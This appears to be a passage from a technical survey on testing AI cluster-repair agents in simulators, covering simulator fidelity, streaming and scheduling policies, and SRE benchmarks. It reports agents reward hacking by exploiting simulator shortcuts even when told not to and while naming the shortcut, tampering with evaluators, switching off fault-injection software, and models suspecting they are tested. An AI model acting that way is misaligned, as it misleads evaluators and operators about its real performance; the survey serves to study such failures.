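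Two language models judged whether each submitted solution relied on the shortcut. The overall rate was 57.1%, and individual agents' rates ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%. The lowest rate is partly due to that agent often running no experiments. When it did run experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

The type of task made an even bigger difference. Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on the device task, 72.5% on a task with near-duplicate records, and 16.3% on a task where the data were pure noise. A single shortcut rate for AI agents therefore means little without a description of the task.

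It is debatable whether looking up a device's history is cheating when the instructions only ask for a high score. Prasad and colleagues repeated the tasks with a rule against relying on this and other shortcuts, and the rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate dropped from 62.2% to 37.8%. Among the runs that both judges counted as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their runs, for instance by naming the shortcut. Telling a repair agent in its prompt not to exploit the simulator may therefore have little effect, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

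Prasad and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark in which agents tampered with the evaluator in about half of the episodes. The benchmark and the two studies above measure different things, so the similarity of their figures is probably a coincidence. None of them gives a rate for agents that repair clusters, so a team would have to measure that rate on its own simulator.

### Solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in

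Whether something counts as an exploit depends on the simulator's purpose. In their June 2026 position paper, *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White separate two purposes that researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) often confuse.

*Solving a simulator* means finding the best result inside it, such as the strongest Go player or a molecule that fits a protein, so it is fair to run a thousand copies at once, return to any earlier state, or try several actions from the same state. Researchers can also use a simulator *as a proxy* to test how an algorithm would learn while operating in the world, where there is only one environment, nothing can go back in time and every mistake counts. Letting the algorithm use parallel copies or resets makes that test unfair.

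Vandergrift and colleagues give the example of Go-Explore, a program that did very well on difficult Atari games by returning to promising earlier states. Some researchers called this cheating. Vandergrift and colleagues argue that it would be cheating in a test of how an agent learns in the world, but is legitimate if the goal is to get the highest score on Atari.

The purpose of using a simulator also affects what to measure. If an algorithm finds an excellent policy halfway through training and then gets worse, someone who only wants to solve the simulator can save the best version and ignore the decline. Someone using the simulator as a proxy for the real world has to count the decline, because a system learning in the world would have gone through it. Researchers also usually discard failed tuning trials, but at a real water-treatment plant the damage from those trials couldn't be undone.

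Vandergrift and colleagues argue that researchers need to say which features of the simulator their results rely on, even if they use whatever gives the fastest results and deal with the simulator's differences from reality later. Otherwise, nobody will know what to fix. This seems right, and researchers can do it in one sentence.

The paper excludes policies trained in a simulator for use in the real world, and it doesn't discuss language-model agents, but its distinction applies fairly well to clusters. An engineer looking for the best schedule for a known set of jobs can let a program rewind the simulated cluster any number of times. Someone testing a repair agent can reset the cluster between incidents, but the agent must not be able to undo a bad command by rewinding the cluster during an incident.

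### Whether developers can patch the flaws

An exploit also shows developers where their simulator is wrong. Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging". After Sims corrected his simulator's physics, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed physical laws. The overflow in Feldt's simulator led him to propose using evolution to find bugs in software, an idea that later grew into a research field.

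*AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026) makes correcting the simulator part of the method. The researchers used language models to evolve policies for deciding which data PostgreSQL, a widely used database, should keep in memory. Early versions of their simulator allowed policies that scanned the entire memory pool at each decision, which would be too slow in practice. They therefore added an outer loop that installs the best policies in PostgreSQL, compares the results with the simulator's predictions and corrects the simulator, for instance by adding the time a decision takes. They found it important to calibrate the simulator against several existing policies, because a version based only on PostgreSQL's default policy had missed behaviour that mattered for others.

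*ArchAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that designs rules for managing a processor's cache, its small, fast memory. One of its designs relied on an operation that the simulator didn't properly support. The paper calls for simulators that are closer to real hardware designs, harder to abuse, and much faster, but these goals conflict. A detailed simulation of one multi-core design can already take 12 to 24 hours, and a search may need thousands of these simulations.

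Fixing one flaw in a simulator may expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied a longer series of patches. Language models searched for loopholes in simulated social rules, such as those on drug patents and credit cards, and the rules were patched after each round. New loopholes kept appearing through all 100 rounds. Many patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so later versions worked the same way but looked more compliant. Rules written in words are probably easier to evade than corrected physics,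 but cluster testers could make the same mistake. For example, if an agent exploits restarts that take no simulated time, a limit of three restarts per incident would leave the flaw in place, and the better fix is to make each restart take as long as it would on a real cluster.

The database researchers had an advantage because they could check every correction against the real system. A team that patches its simulated cluster until it sees no more exploits can't tell whether the flaws are gone or the remaining exploits are just harder to spot. To find out, it needs to repeat some simulated runs on real machines, and it should choose some of them from the agent's most surprising successes.

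### When an agent recognizes the test

An agent can also get a misleading score by behaving differently when it is being tested. Charles Ofria, a researcher in digital evolution, wanted to stop his self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the new program's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. The programs' speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

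Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones, but this only partly worked. Some programs now randomly skipped the tasks that sped them up. A program that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking how fast programs copied themselves in the normal environment.

Ofria's programs had no understanding of what a test was, but language models can write that they suspect they are being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 did this more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

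A simulated cluster contains many hints that it is not real, such as tidy machine names, no other users and a history only ten minutes long. An agent that notices them might take more care than usual, which would make its score too high, or might take risks because nothing real is at stake. To see whether the hints matter, a tester can run the same incidents with and without the most obvious ones and compare the agent's commands and scores. If they differ, the results from the more realistic version are the better guide, though the agent may still have recognized that version as a test.

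## Policies for networks and clusters, from simulator to deployment

Video streaming, network control and job scheduling are closer to cluster repair than robots and cars are, because the system under test is a computer system and its operators can sometimes try a new policy on live traffic. Researchers in these fields usually develop policies in a simulator or in an emulator, which runs real software over an artificial network. Some of these policies have served real users or run on real clusters, with mixed results.

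### A randomized trial on live television

A streaming service cuts video into short chunks and keeps several versions of each, from small and blurry to large and sharp. An algorithm picks which version of each chunk to send. If the version is too large for the viewer's connection, the buffer of downloaded video runs out and playback stalls.

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, compared such algorithms on Puffer, a website they built that streams live television to the public. Puffer assigned each visit to an algorithm at random, and viewers didn't know which one they had. In just over a year it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 people. The main experiment took about eight months of that time and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing, divided among five algorithms:

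- BBA is a simple rule that chooses larger chunks when the buffer is fuller.
- MPC-HM estimates the connection's speed from the last five chunks and plans several chunks ahead.
- RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious version of MPC-HM.
- Pensieve is a neural network that learned to choose chunks by trial and error in a simulator.
- Fugu plans ahead as MPC-HM does, but uses a neural network, trained on data from Puffer itself, to predict how long each possible chunk would take to arrive.

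A paired test is impossible here because nobody can watch the same broadcast over the same connection twice. Random assignment can replace pairing because, with enough visits, every algorithm gets roughly the same mix of good and bad connections. Production incidents don't repeat exactly either, so the operator of a real cluster could also assign live incidents to agents at random.

| | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) | Variation in quality (dB) |
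|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

Pensieve beat BBA, a simple rule, and both MPC algorithms in its developers' own tests, which used emulation and a few real networks. On Puffer it stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its picture quality was clearly worse. Only Fugu consistently beat BBA on both stalls and quality.

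### The same algorithm trained in two places

Yan and colleagues also checked whether an emulator would have predicted these results. They ran their video server locally and replayed recorded speeds of American broadband connections, following the method Pensieve's developers had used. In the emulator, nearly every algorithm looked like a reasonable compromise between stalls and quality. Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM had the best picture, but the order on the website was quite different.

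They then trained a second version of Fugu in the emulator and put it on the website. In a comparison of 44,326 streams, it did far worse than the version trained on Puffer's data, and worse than every other algorithm. The two versions had the same design, so the difference came from their training data.

Unrepresentative recordings seem to explain only part of Pensieve's poor performance. Speeds in the broadband recordings had a noticeably different distribution from Puffer's, so the team retrained Pensieve on speeds sampled from real Puffer sessions and tested it for a month, over 244,028 streams. It improved, but it was still significantly worse than both BBA and Fugu.

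Even a recording of speeds from the right place omits changes in delay and competing traffic, and it doesn't show how the speed would have changed with a different chunk size. Fugu's predictor avoids some of these gaps by learning from the size of each chunk and how long it took to arrive. Its task is also easier than Pensieve's. Each prediction can be checked within seconds, while Pensieve has to learn from the consequences of a series of decisions, which requires an environment that reacts to them.

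This suggests that a repair agent can learn some things from production records without a simulator, such as how long restarts take or how often a certain warning precedes a crash. It needs a reactive environment only for the parts of the job where its own actions change what happens next.

Fugu's performance depended on the design of its predictor as well as on real data. When Yan and colleagues replaced its range of predicted times with a single best guess, video stalled for about five times as long. Replacing the neural network with a linear model made stalls 2.5 times as bad. Versions of the predictor up to 11 months old did as well as one retrained every day, although the researchers suspect that old versions would eventually become outdated.

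### How much live testing it takes

Only 4% of the streams in the main experiment stalled, so a few bad connections can change an algorithm's average time spent stalled. Even with at least 2.5 years of viewing per algorithm, the 95% interval for this time extended 13% to 21% of the measured value in each direction. With one year of viewing per algorithm, a 20% improvement would have been undetectable.

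Earlier papers had claimed improvements of 3% to 25%, based on recorded speeds or on real tests lasting hours or days. Some of those improvements may be real, but the tests were too short to show it. An emulator avoids the noise by giving every algorithm identical conditions, which makes the comparison precise, but the comparison covers only those conditions.

Operators comparing good repair agents will face the same difficulty. Suppose one agent fails on 4% of incidents and another on 3.2%, a relative improvement of 20%. An operator would need about 8,500 live incidents for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Few operators could collect that many before one of the agents became obsolete. Live trials are therefore better suited to detecting large differences, or to measuring outcomes that vary less than success and failure do, such as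 recovery time.

### Was the test fair to Pensieve?

To set Pensieve up properly, Yan and colleagues asked its developers for advice, trained six versions and used the one that did best in trials on a few real networks. They still give several reasons not to dismiss Pensieve.

Pensieve is designed to maximize the amount of data per second of video, but the experiment scored picture quality. The team couldn't change Pensieve's goal, and Pensieve also lacked the information about the quality of upcoming chunks that the other four algorithms received. It did better when measured on data per second, coming second behind BBA.

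The original evaluation had also focused mostly on a single video, but Puffer needed a version that could handle many, which Pensieve's developers had tested less. Yan and colleagues say that Pensieve could still be useful where a service plays similar, pre-recorded videos over familiar networks. All of Puffer's video came from one server at a university, so the ranking might differ for a commercial service with servers close to its viewers.

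A test at Facebook provides some evidence in Pensieve's favour. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen, Dimmery and colleagues, 2020) reports that a learned policy of the same general kind beat the company's hand-written rules over a week and more than 30 million streaming sessions. The preprint of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) gives the improvement as 1.6% more data per second, and the published version adds that the test found no change in stalls beyond statistical noise. So a policy trained in simulation can beat hand-written rules in deployment, but only a very large service could have measured a benefit this small.

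### When conditions differ from training

Other tests show more directly that a learned policy's advantage depends on conditions like those it was trained on. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) trained and tested Pensieve in emulation on six sets of network speeds, two recorded from mobile networks and four artificial. Pensieve beat a simple buffer rule when the training and test speeds came from the same set, but usually did worse than the rule when they came from different sets, sometimes by a large margin.

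Their remedy is to switch from the policy to the rule when the policy faces conditions it may not handle well. They tried three warning signs: network speeds unlike those in training, disagreement among several copies of the policy trained from different starting points, and disagreement among several estimates of how well the session would go. The system switches only after a warning has persisted for several steps, so one odd reading doesn't trigger it. Early results suggest that this can keep much of the policy's benefit in familiar conditions while limiting the damage in unfamiliar ones, but the choice of warning sign made a large difference.

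A repair agent could have a similar fallback, such as a fixed procedure that isolates the suspect machines and calls an engineer. The tester would then have to score the agent and the fallback together, and include incidents that should trigger a handover. If the simulated cluster contained only familiar faults, the fallback would seem unnecessary.

*GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports a comparable problem in congestion control, which decides how fast a computer sends data into a network. A policy trained in artificial networks did well in new networks of the same kind but did worse than BBR, a widely used rule, on recordings of real networks. Training on real recordings did not solve the problem, because a policy trained on either mobile or wired connections did worse than BBR on the other type.

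The policies' lead over simple rules shrank as the training range widened. Even a policy that beat a rule on average lost to it in a substantial fraction of networks. Xia and colleagues therefore search for simulated networks where the rule does much better than the current policy, and add them to the training. A large gap means the policy has room to improve on that network. Compared with ordinary training, this method improved performance by 8–25% for video, 14–24% for congestion control and 15% for sharing requests among servers.

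The same search would work as a test. Even if an agent scores 80% on a simulated cluster and the team's existing repair script scores 60%, the team should look first at incidents that the script fixes and the agent doesn't, because those would turn out worse if the agent took over.

### Recordings shaped by the old policy

A replayed recording can mislead even if it comes from the right network and covers the right conditions, because the old policy's choices affected the measurements. Suppose a connection takes 0.2 seconds to get going and then carries 10 megabits per second. An old algorithm sends 1-megabit chunks, and each arrives in 0.3 seconds, so the recorded speed is about 3.3 megabits per second. A simulator that replays this speed will predict that a 4-megabit chunk takes 1.2 seconds. That is twice the 0.6 seconds it would take on the real connection, so an algorithm that sends larger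 chunks will look slower than it is.

Collecting more recordings from the old algorithm would not help, because they would contain the same bias. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2023) uses a randomized trial to remove it. If viewers are assigned to algorithms at random, the underlying state of their connections has the same distribution in every group, so any systematic difference between the speeds recorded in two groups must come from the algorithms.

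CausalSim uses this fact to split each recorded speed into a hidden network condition and the effect of the chunk the algorithm chose. It learns a model in which the hidden conditions look alike in every group. To simulate a new algorithm, it keeps the hidden condition from the recording, substitutes the new algorithm's choice of chunk, and calculates the speed that would have resulted. In the example above, it would have to infer that the connection has a fixed delay from the speeds recorded for small and large chunks.

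In tests on artificial data and on more than ten months of data from Puffer, CausalSim reduced simulation error by an average of 53% compared with expert-designed simulators and 61% compared with ordinary machine-learning models. It also led to different conclusions about which streaming algorithms work well, and a real deployment supported those conclusions.

Records of cluster repairs have a worse version of this bias, because engineers choose their responses according to how serious an incident looks. If they restart large jobs at once but leave small ones alone for a few minutes, and large jobs take longer to recover, quick restarts will appear to cause long outages, and an agent trained in a simulator built from those records would learn to wait before restarting jobs.

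Operators can't restart jobs at random just to get better data, but they could randomize between acceptable choices, such as waiting two minutes or four before restarting a job that has stopped reporting progress. Even a little randomization would help separate the effect of the response from the seriousness of the incident. It would provide no data on responses that nobody tried, so a simulator's predictions would still be guesses when an agent does something no engineer would do.

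### Simulated gains on real clusters

Language models now write scheduling rules and other policies for clusters, and the process depends heavily on simulators. Cheng and colleagues explain that a real system's code is often too large for a model to process at once, and that a simulator can score a candidate policy orders of magnitude faster than the real system can.

The best-known result comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that helps Borg, Google's cluster manager, decide which machine should run each job. The scores came from a simulator built from snapshots of past workloads. Google then deployed the rule across its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's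 computing resources.

That is strong evidence that a policy chosen in a simulator can work at the largest scale. Scheduling is a favourable case, though, because records of which jobs ran, and how much processing power and memory they needed, contain most of the information required to simulate it. Diagnosing a hung job depends on details that those records omit. Deploying a single rule also doesn't test how well the simulator ranks competing rules.

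SchedMate allows a closer comparison between simulation and a physical cluster. It improves existing schedulers for deep-learning jobs by having language models read source code, logs and records of earlier jobs. Its simulator's results were within 3.7% of measurements on a physical cluster. SchedMate cut the average time to finish a job by a factor of 1.24 on that cluster, and by factors of 1.23 to 1.91 in simulations of four production workloads.

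An error of 3.7% is small compared with a gain of that size. It would matter more when choosing between two good schedulers that differ by 2%, unless the simulator made about the same error for both. The lower end of the simulated range nearly matches the physical result, and the higher figures may be just as accurate for their workloads.

In one case, the gain was larger on a real system than in simulation. Glia, a team of language-model agents, designed a method for distributing requests among the GPUs that run a language model. In simulation, the method cut average completion time by a factor of 2.2 compared with sending each request to the least busy GPU. On a real system with four GPUs, it reduced slowdown by a factor of more than 4.5. Completion time and slowdown are different measures, so this doesn't prove that the simulator underestimated the gain, but it shows that gains don't always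 shrink outside simulation.

### Why the reported gains are hard to compare

Shen and colleagues collected results from many such studies. The largest factors came from simulators and other offline tests, and most factors from real clusters were between 1.02 and 1.79. The table shows some of the results.

| | Where measured | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancer from Cheng and colleagues | offline test | earlier algorithm | runs 5.3 times as fast |
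| Glia | simulator | least-busy rule | completion time 2.2 times lower |
| SchedMate | simulator | existing schedulers | completion time 1.23–1.91 times lower |
| SchedMate | real cluster | existing schedulers | completion time 1.24 times lower |
| Autopoiesis (serving policies) | real cluster | SpotServe, a published system | finishes 1.79 times as fast |
| OptiCo (training set-ups) | real cluster | best expert set-up | 1.02 times the efficiency |
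| AlphaEvolve | production | Google's existing rule | 0.7% of resources recovered |

Shen and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that simulators exaggerate, because the studies also differ in their workloads, their scale and the strength of the system each method replaced. OptiCo, for example, had to beat a set-up that experts had already tuned, which left little room for improvement. A small percentage gain on a large system can also save more than a large factor on a small one. In a fleet of 100,000 machines, 0.7% is 700 machines, far more than anyone could save on a four-GPU test system.

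Some gains shrink because they apply to only one part of a larger job. AlphaEvolve also sped up the matrix-multiplication kernels used to train Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, but this shortened the whole training run by only 1%. If the kernels took about 5% of the training time, a 23% speedup would save about 1% of the total, so simulator error isn't needed to explain the difference.

The percentage of time a repair agent saves will shrink in the same way. Suppose diagnosing a failure takes 10 minutes, and restarting the job and repeating lost work takes another 50. An agent that diagnoses twice as fast saves 5 minutes of that hour, or 8%. Timing only the diagnosis in a simulated cluster would give a saving of 50%, which is also correct.

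Primus, which tunes how a training job is split across GPUs, gained more from a better evaluator than from a better agent. The evaluator predicts the speed of each set-up with a model calibrated by measurements on a single machine. With the same agent, this model led to set-ups with 36% higher projected throughput than a purely theoretical model did. Replacing a general coding agent with Primus's own agent added only 10%.

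With the theoretical model, an exhaustive search of 530 set-ups also beat the language-model agent, with a projected gain of 8.6% against the agent's 2.3%. This might mean that a poor evaluator can reverse the order of two search methods. Showing that would require the agent to beat the exhaustive search under the calibrated model, but the published comparison doesn't include that pairing. Part of Primus's measured 27% gain over a published set-up comes from switching to a less precise number format.

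Shen and colleagues recommend reporting simulated and deployed results separately, along with the evaluator's accuracy. They also point out that the cost of these searches, often a few dollars, leaves out the cost of building the simulator. For a repair agent, building the simulator will probably cost far more than the search.

### A simulator that copied the wrong things

Building a simulator that closely copied the real system's structure hindered the work in *AI-Driven Research for Databases*, which used language models to evolve rules for which pages of data PostgreSQL should keep in memory. Recompiling the database, loading the data and running the test queries takes about an hour per candidate, so trying 250 would take 11 days.

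The researchers' first simulator reproduced the internal data structures of PostgreSQL's memory manager, because they expected any rule evolved there to be easy to move into the real database. The search soon got stuck. The memory manager records how recently queries have used each page, but another part of the database records how far a running query has got through a table. The best existing rule uses that progress to estimate when a query will next need each page, so a search limited to the memory manager's own data could not have found that rule or a better one.

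The simulator reproduced one component accurately but left out its connection to another. A simulated cluster could easily repeat this mistake by copying a monitoring system in detail while omitting the scheduler's records. An agent might then fail at a diagnosis that engineers make by checking which job started on a machine just before the trouble began. A developer might waste weeks on the agent's reasoning when the low score was due only to the missing records.

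The researchers overcame this problem with the outer loop that corrects the simulator against PostgreSQL. Over five generations, the loop created variants of the simulator, ran 50 rounds of search for a good rule in each, and ranked the variants by how well their best rules performed in the real database.

The real measurements exposed a flaw in the simulator's scoring, which had counted how often a page was already in memory and treated every miss as equally slow. PostgreSQL must write a changed page to disk before removing it, which takes about 200 microseconds, while reading the next page in a sequence takes about 20. Once the score included these delays, the search began to favour rules that remove unchanged pages first.

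With the best rule, the real database found data in memory up to 19.8% more often than with the strongest existing rule, and read 11.4% less data from disk. These measurements used the same family of queries as the search, so they don't show how the rule would do on different work.

A second experiment, on choosing which indexes a database should build, does include such a check. An index speeds up searches but takes up space. Researchers usually score an index-choosing method by the database's estimate of each query's cost, but this estimate predicted actual speed poorly. One method cut estimated cost by 49.7% and another by 42.6%, yet the first made queries 8% slower. The database calculates the estimate as if every page came from disk, even when it is already in memory.

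Timing real queries fixed that problem, but repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than the difference between methods, because queries pushed one another's data out of memory. The system eventually warmed up and timed each query by itself, in a fixed order. The resulting method made queries up to 6.3% faster on the benchmark used in the search, and 5.8% faster on one not used in the search.

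Isolating the queries also removed interference that a busy production database would have. That was reasonable during the search because it kept the score stable, but a final test should restore the interference. Similarly, a simulated cluster can run one job at a time during the search to make results repeatable, but the final test should run jobs concurrently so that they interfere with each other.

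### Accurate step times and inaccurate failures

Simulators of large training jobs now have high reported accuracy. *SimAI* (2025), from Alibaba, reports 98.1% average agreement with real measurements. PrismLLM's reported average error is lower, at 0.58%, but it runs part of the job on real GPUs.

These figures describe how long a training step or a whole job takes, mostly when nothing is broken. Failures make up so little of a job's running time that a simulator can ignore them and still look accurate. If a job runs for 30 days and hangs 50 times for half an hour each, the hangs take up 25 of its 720 hours. A simulator that left them out but got everything else right would underestimate the job's length by only 3.5%.

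Different faults can also have the same effect on step time. If one GPU slows down, the other GPUs wait for it, which might add 0.2 seconds to every step of the job. A congested network link could cause the same delay. The correct repair is to replace a machine in the first case and to move traffic in the second. A simulator that adds 0.2 seconds in both cases gets the timing right, but an agent can tell the faults apart only if the simulator also gets the telemetry right.

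Much of what happens after a failure depends on software that a healthy job never uses, such as timeouts, retries and the code that reloads saved progress. Measurements of healthy steps can't reveal errors in how a simulator models this software. In Deng and colleagues' case, a ten-minute timer determined when the hung job crashed. A simulator with a one-minute timer would predict normal steps equally well, but an agent would have a tenth of the time to examine the job before it crashed.

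To validate a simulated cluster for repair agents, engineers would need to inject the same fault into the real and simulated clusters and compare what happens. The table gives an invented example.

| | Real cluster | Simulated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Normal step time | 10.0 s | 10.1 s |
| Time from fault until all GPUs stop | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| First error message | after 10 minutes | at once |
| Machine named in the message | none | the faulty one |
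| Work lost after the restart | 12 minutes | none |

A paper could truthfully report that this simulator has a 1% error in step time and reproduces how quickly a stall spreads. But an agent tested on it could find the faulty machine by reading one message, and would never learn that a restart has any downside.

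## Agents that diagnose and repair computing systems: benchmarks and field reports

Most published tests of repair agents use online services such as web shops, not AI training jobs. These services need no GPUs, and a tester can break them in hundreds of ways. The tests show what agents do when they have to act on a live system. Several recent studies have examined how much the scores depend on the choice of faults and telemetry.

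### SREGym's ninety problems

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 SRE problems that run on Kubernetes. Each problem starts a working application, such as a hotel booking service, sends it artificial customer traffic and breaks something. The agent can read metrics, logs and traces, and run commands that change the system. It submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair.

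Many earlier benchmarks create symptoms directly, for instance by dropping network packets, so the only repair is to stop the tool that drops them. Most of SREGym's faults can be properly repaired, for example by correcting a wrong port number or restoring a missing setting. SREGym also hides its fault-injection software from the agent. In two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent could find the fault-injection software and switch it off. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, a script that keeps restarting programs can clear the alert without fixing the defect.

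SREGym can add noise to imitate a busy production system. Every five minutes it starts two brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. A program scores the repair by checking that the fault is gone and the system is healthy. A language model scores the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. The model's verdicts agreed with a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

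Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent designed for SRE, and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The table gives the percentage of runs with both a correct diagnosis and a working repair. The first four result columns show results without noise.

| | Problems from older benchmarks (34) | New problems, similar faults (43) | New kinds of failure (13) | All 90 | All 90, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
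| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 61 | 71 | 28 | 61 | 54 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 58 | 61 | 15 | 53 | 46 |
| Stratus (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 64 | 59 | 18 | 55 | 40 |
| Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | 27 | 33 | 10 | 27 | 27 |

Every agent did much worse on the new kinds of failure, which include hardware faults and combinations of faults. That is a bad sign for training clusters, where hardware matters a great deal. The figures in that column are rough, though, because they come from only 13 problems with three attempts at each. Claude Code's success rate on these problems rose from 28% to 49% when noise was added, probably by chance, since noise shouldn't help.

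In one hardware problem, a disk returns occasional read errors, which crash the databases on that machine. In nine runs without noise, no agent's diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's handling of errors. None suggested that the disk might be faulty, though the databases were reporting input/output errors.

The agents also struggled with metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the trigger is gone. In one example, a brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, and the application retries each one up to 30 times, which keeps it overloaded. Agents usually found the excessive retry setting but never worked out how it combined with the system's limited resources.

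In another metastable problem, an agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds and blamed a netem rule that did not exist. Testers often inject faults with netem, a Linux tool that imitates slow networks. The agent may have been looking for a fault that a tester would inject rather than one that would arise on its own. An agent with that habit could do well on a simulated cluster but waste time on a real one.

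Clark and colleagues describe their scenarios as high-fidelity because the scenarios use real cloud software, faults at several levels of the system, and noise. They base this claim on the scenarios' design rather than on a comparison with production incidents.

### A continuous stream of faults

An on-call engineer has to notice that something is wrong before diagnosing it, and may face several incidents at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under these conditions. About 60 faults occur in a demonstration application over an hour, followed by 30 minutes with no new ones. On average, about six faults are active at once. The agent gets a turn every two minutes and can see the full history of alerts and its own notes.

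The faults come from a catalogue of 700. Some are changes to the application's code that pass its basic tests and go out through the normal release process, so the agent can repair them by rolling back the release or correcting the code. The mix of faults follows a study of serious incidents at one large cloud provider, where code bugs caused 27% of incidents and infrastructure problems caused 15.8%.

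Each fault has three stages. Let $a_f$, $b_f$ and $c_f$ be 1 if the agent links fault $f$ to the right alerts, names its cause and repairs it, and 0 otherwise. With $|F|$ faults, the score is

$$100\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f}\frac{a_f+a_fb_f+a_fb_fc_f}{3}$$

where $d$ is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords. An agent that linked every fault to its alerts and did nothing else would score 33.

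The table shows results for five of the ten methods, averaged over three applications. ReAct is a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. Keep-agent groups alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once per turn. Runbook uses no language model.

| | Linked to alerts | Cause named | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent (Kimi K2.5) | 78% | 49% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
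| Runbook | 66% | 36% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ReAct (Kimi K2.5) | 69% | 8% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 50% | 14% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 41% | 7% | 0% | 14.3 |

Runbook, which came second, uses a table that assigns one action to each type of alert. For example, it undoes the latest release if requests fail and restarts a program that has crashed. The same team wrote the alerts and the table, which may have helped Runbook. The language models were also cheap, so stronger models might well beat it. Still, anyone testing a cluster agent should also run a script like this for comparison.

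The agents that acted usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. ReAct carried out 46 actions, and 44 of them targeted faults that it never repaired. Some agents made things worse. Compared with runs where nobody intervened, users had 32% more failed or slow requests when Codex used Kimi K2.5, but 14% fewer when it used GPT-5.6 Luna. A cluster test should include runs in which no agent acts, because a score that only counts repairs would not show this harm.

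Repair rates are low partly because each fault disappears after 4 to 12 minutes, and repairs after that get no credit. In one case, Claude Code found the right service but tried three other changes before undoing the faulty release. By then the fault was due to disappear in two minutes, which was too soon for the repair to take effect. In shorter runs where faults stayed until the end, ReAct repaired 50% of them in runs with five faults and 18% in runs with ten. Those runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not be the only reason for the gap.

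Tian and colleagues say the schedule is a stress test, not a typical hour in production. They acknowledge that their fault mix comes from a single provider's incidents in 2020–21 and that the application's two "sites" share one physical machine in the main tests.

### Methods that do well on one dataset

Researchers have studied transfer between datasets more thoroughly for older diagnostic methods, which use statistics to rank the services most likely to have caused a failure. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) compares 21 methods on artificial data and on three demonstration applications with injected faults.

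The table compares four of them with a random choice. Each figure is the chance that the faulty service is among a method's first $k$ guesses, averaged over $k$ from 1 to 5. The first two columns use artificial data from programs written to test two of the methods, RCD and CIRCA. The other two columns average the results for five types of fault in a shop and a railway booking system.

| | RCD's data | CIRCA's data | Online Boutique | Train Ticket |
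|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| RCD | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| CausalRCA | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| NSigma | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| BARO | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

RCD was excellent on data from its own generator but barely better than chance on Train Ticket. CausalRCA did worse than chance on both artificial datasets but well on Online Boutique. Someone who chose a method using only one of the artificial datasets could easily have chosen badly.

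NSigma and BARO are simple. NSigma checks how many standard deviations each metric moved after the fault began, and BARO does much the same with medians. Most of the more complicated methods estimate which metrics influence which others. One, CIRCA, averaged 0.69 on Train Ticket and took over an hour per case, while NSigma took a hundredth of a second.

Simple rules probably do well here because the tester creates faults in ways that directly change the metrics. For example, overloading a service's processor makes its processor metric jump, and a rule that looks for jumps will find it. A hung training job gives such a rule much less information, because every machine stops at once.

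The rules also had help that production systems don't provide. For the figures in the table, NSigma, BARO and RCD were given the exact time the fault began. When Pham gave them a time 60 seconds late, NSigma's result on Train Ticket fell from 0.79 to 0.05, while BARO's hardly changed. Pham is one of BARO's developers, but NSigma's weakness is clear regardless. Testers using a simulated cluster should make the agent work out the start time itself.

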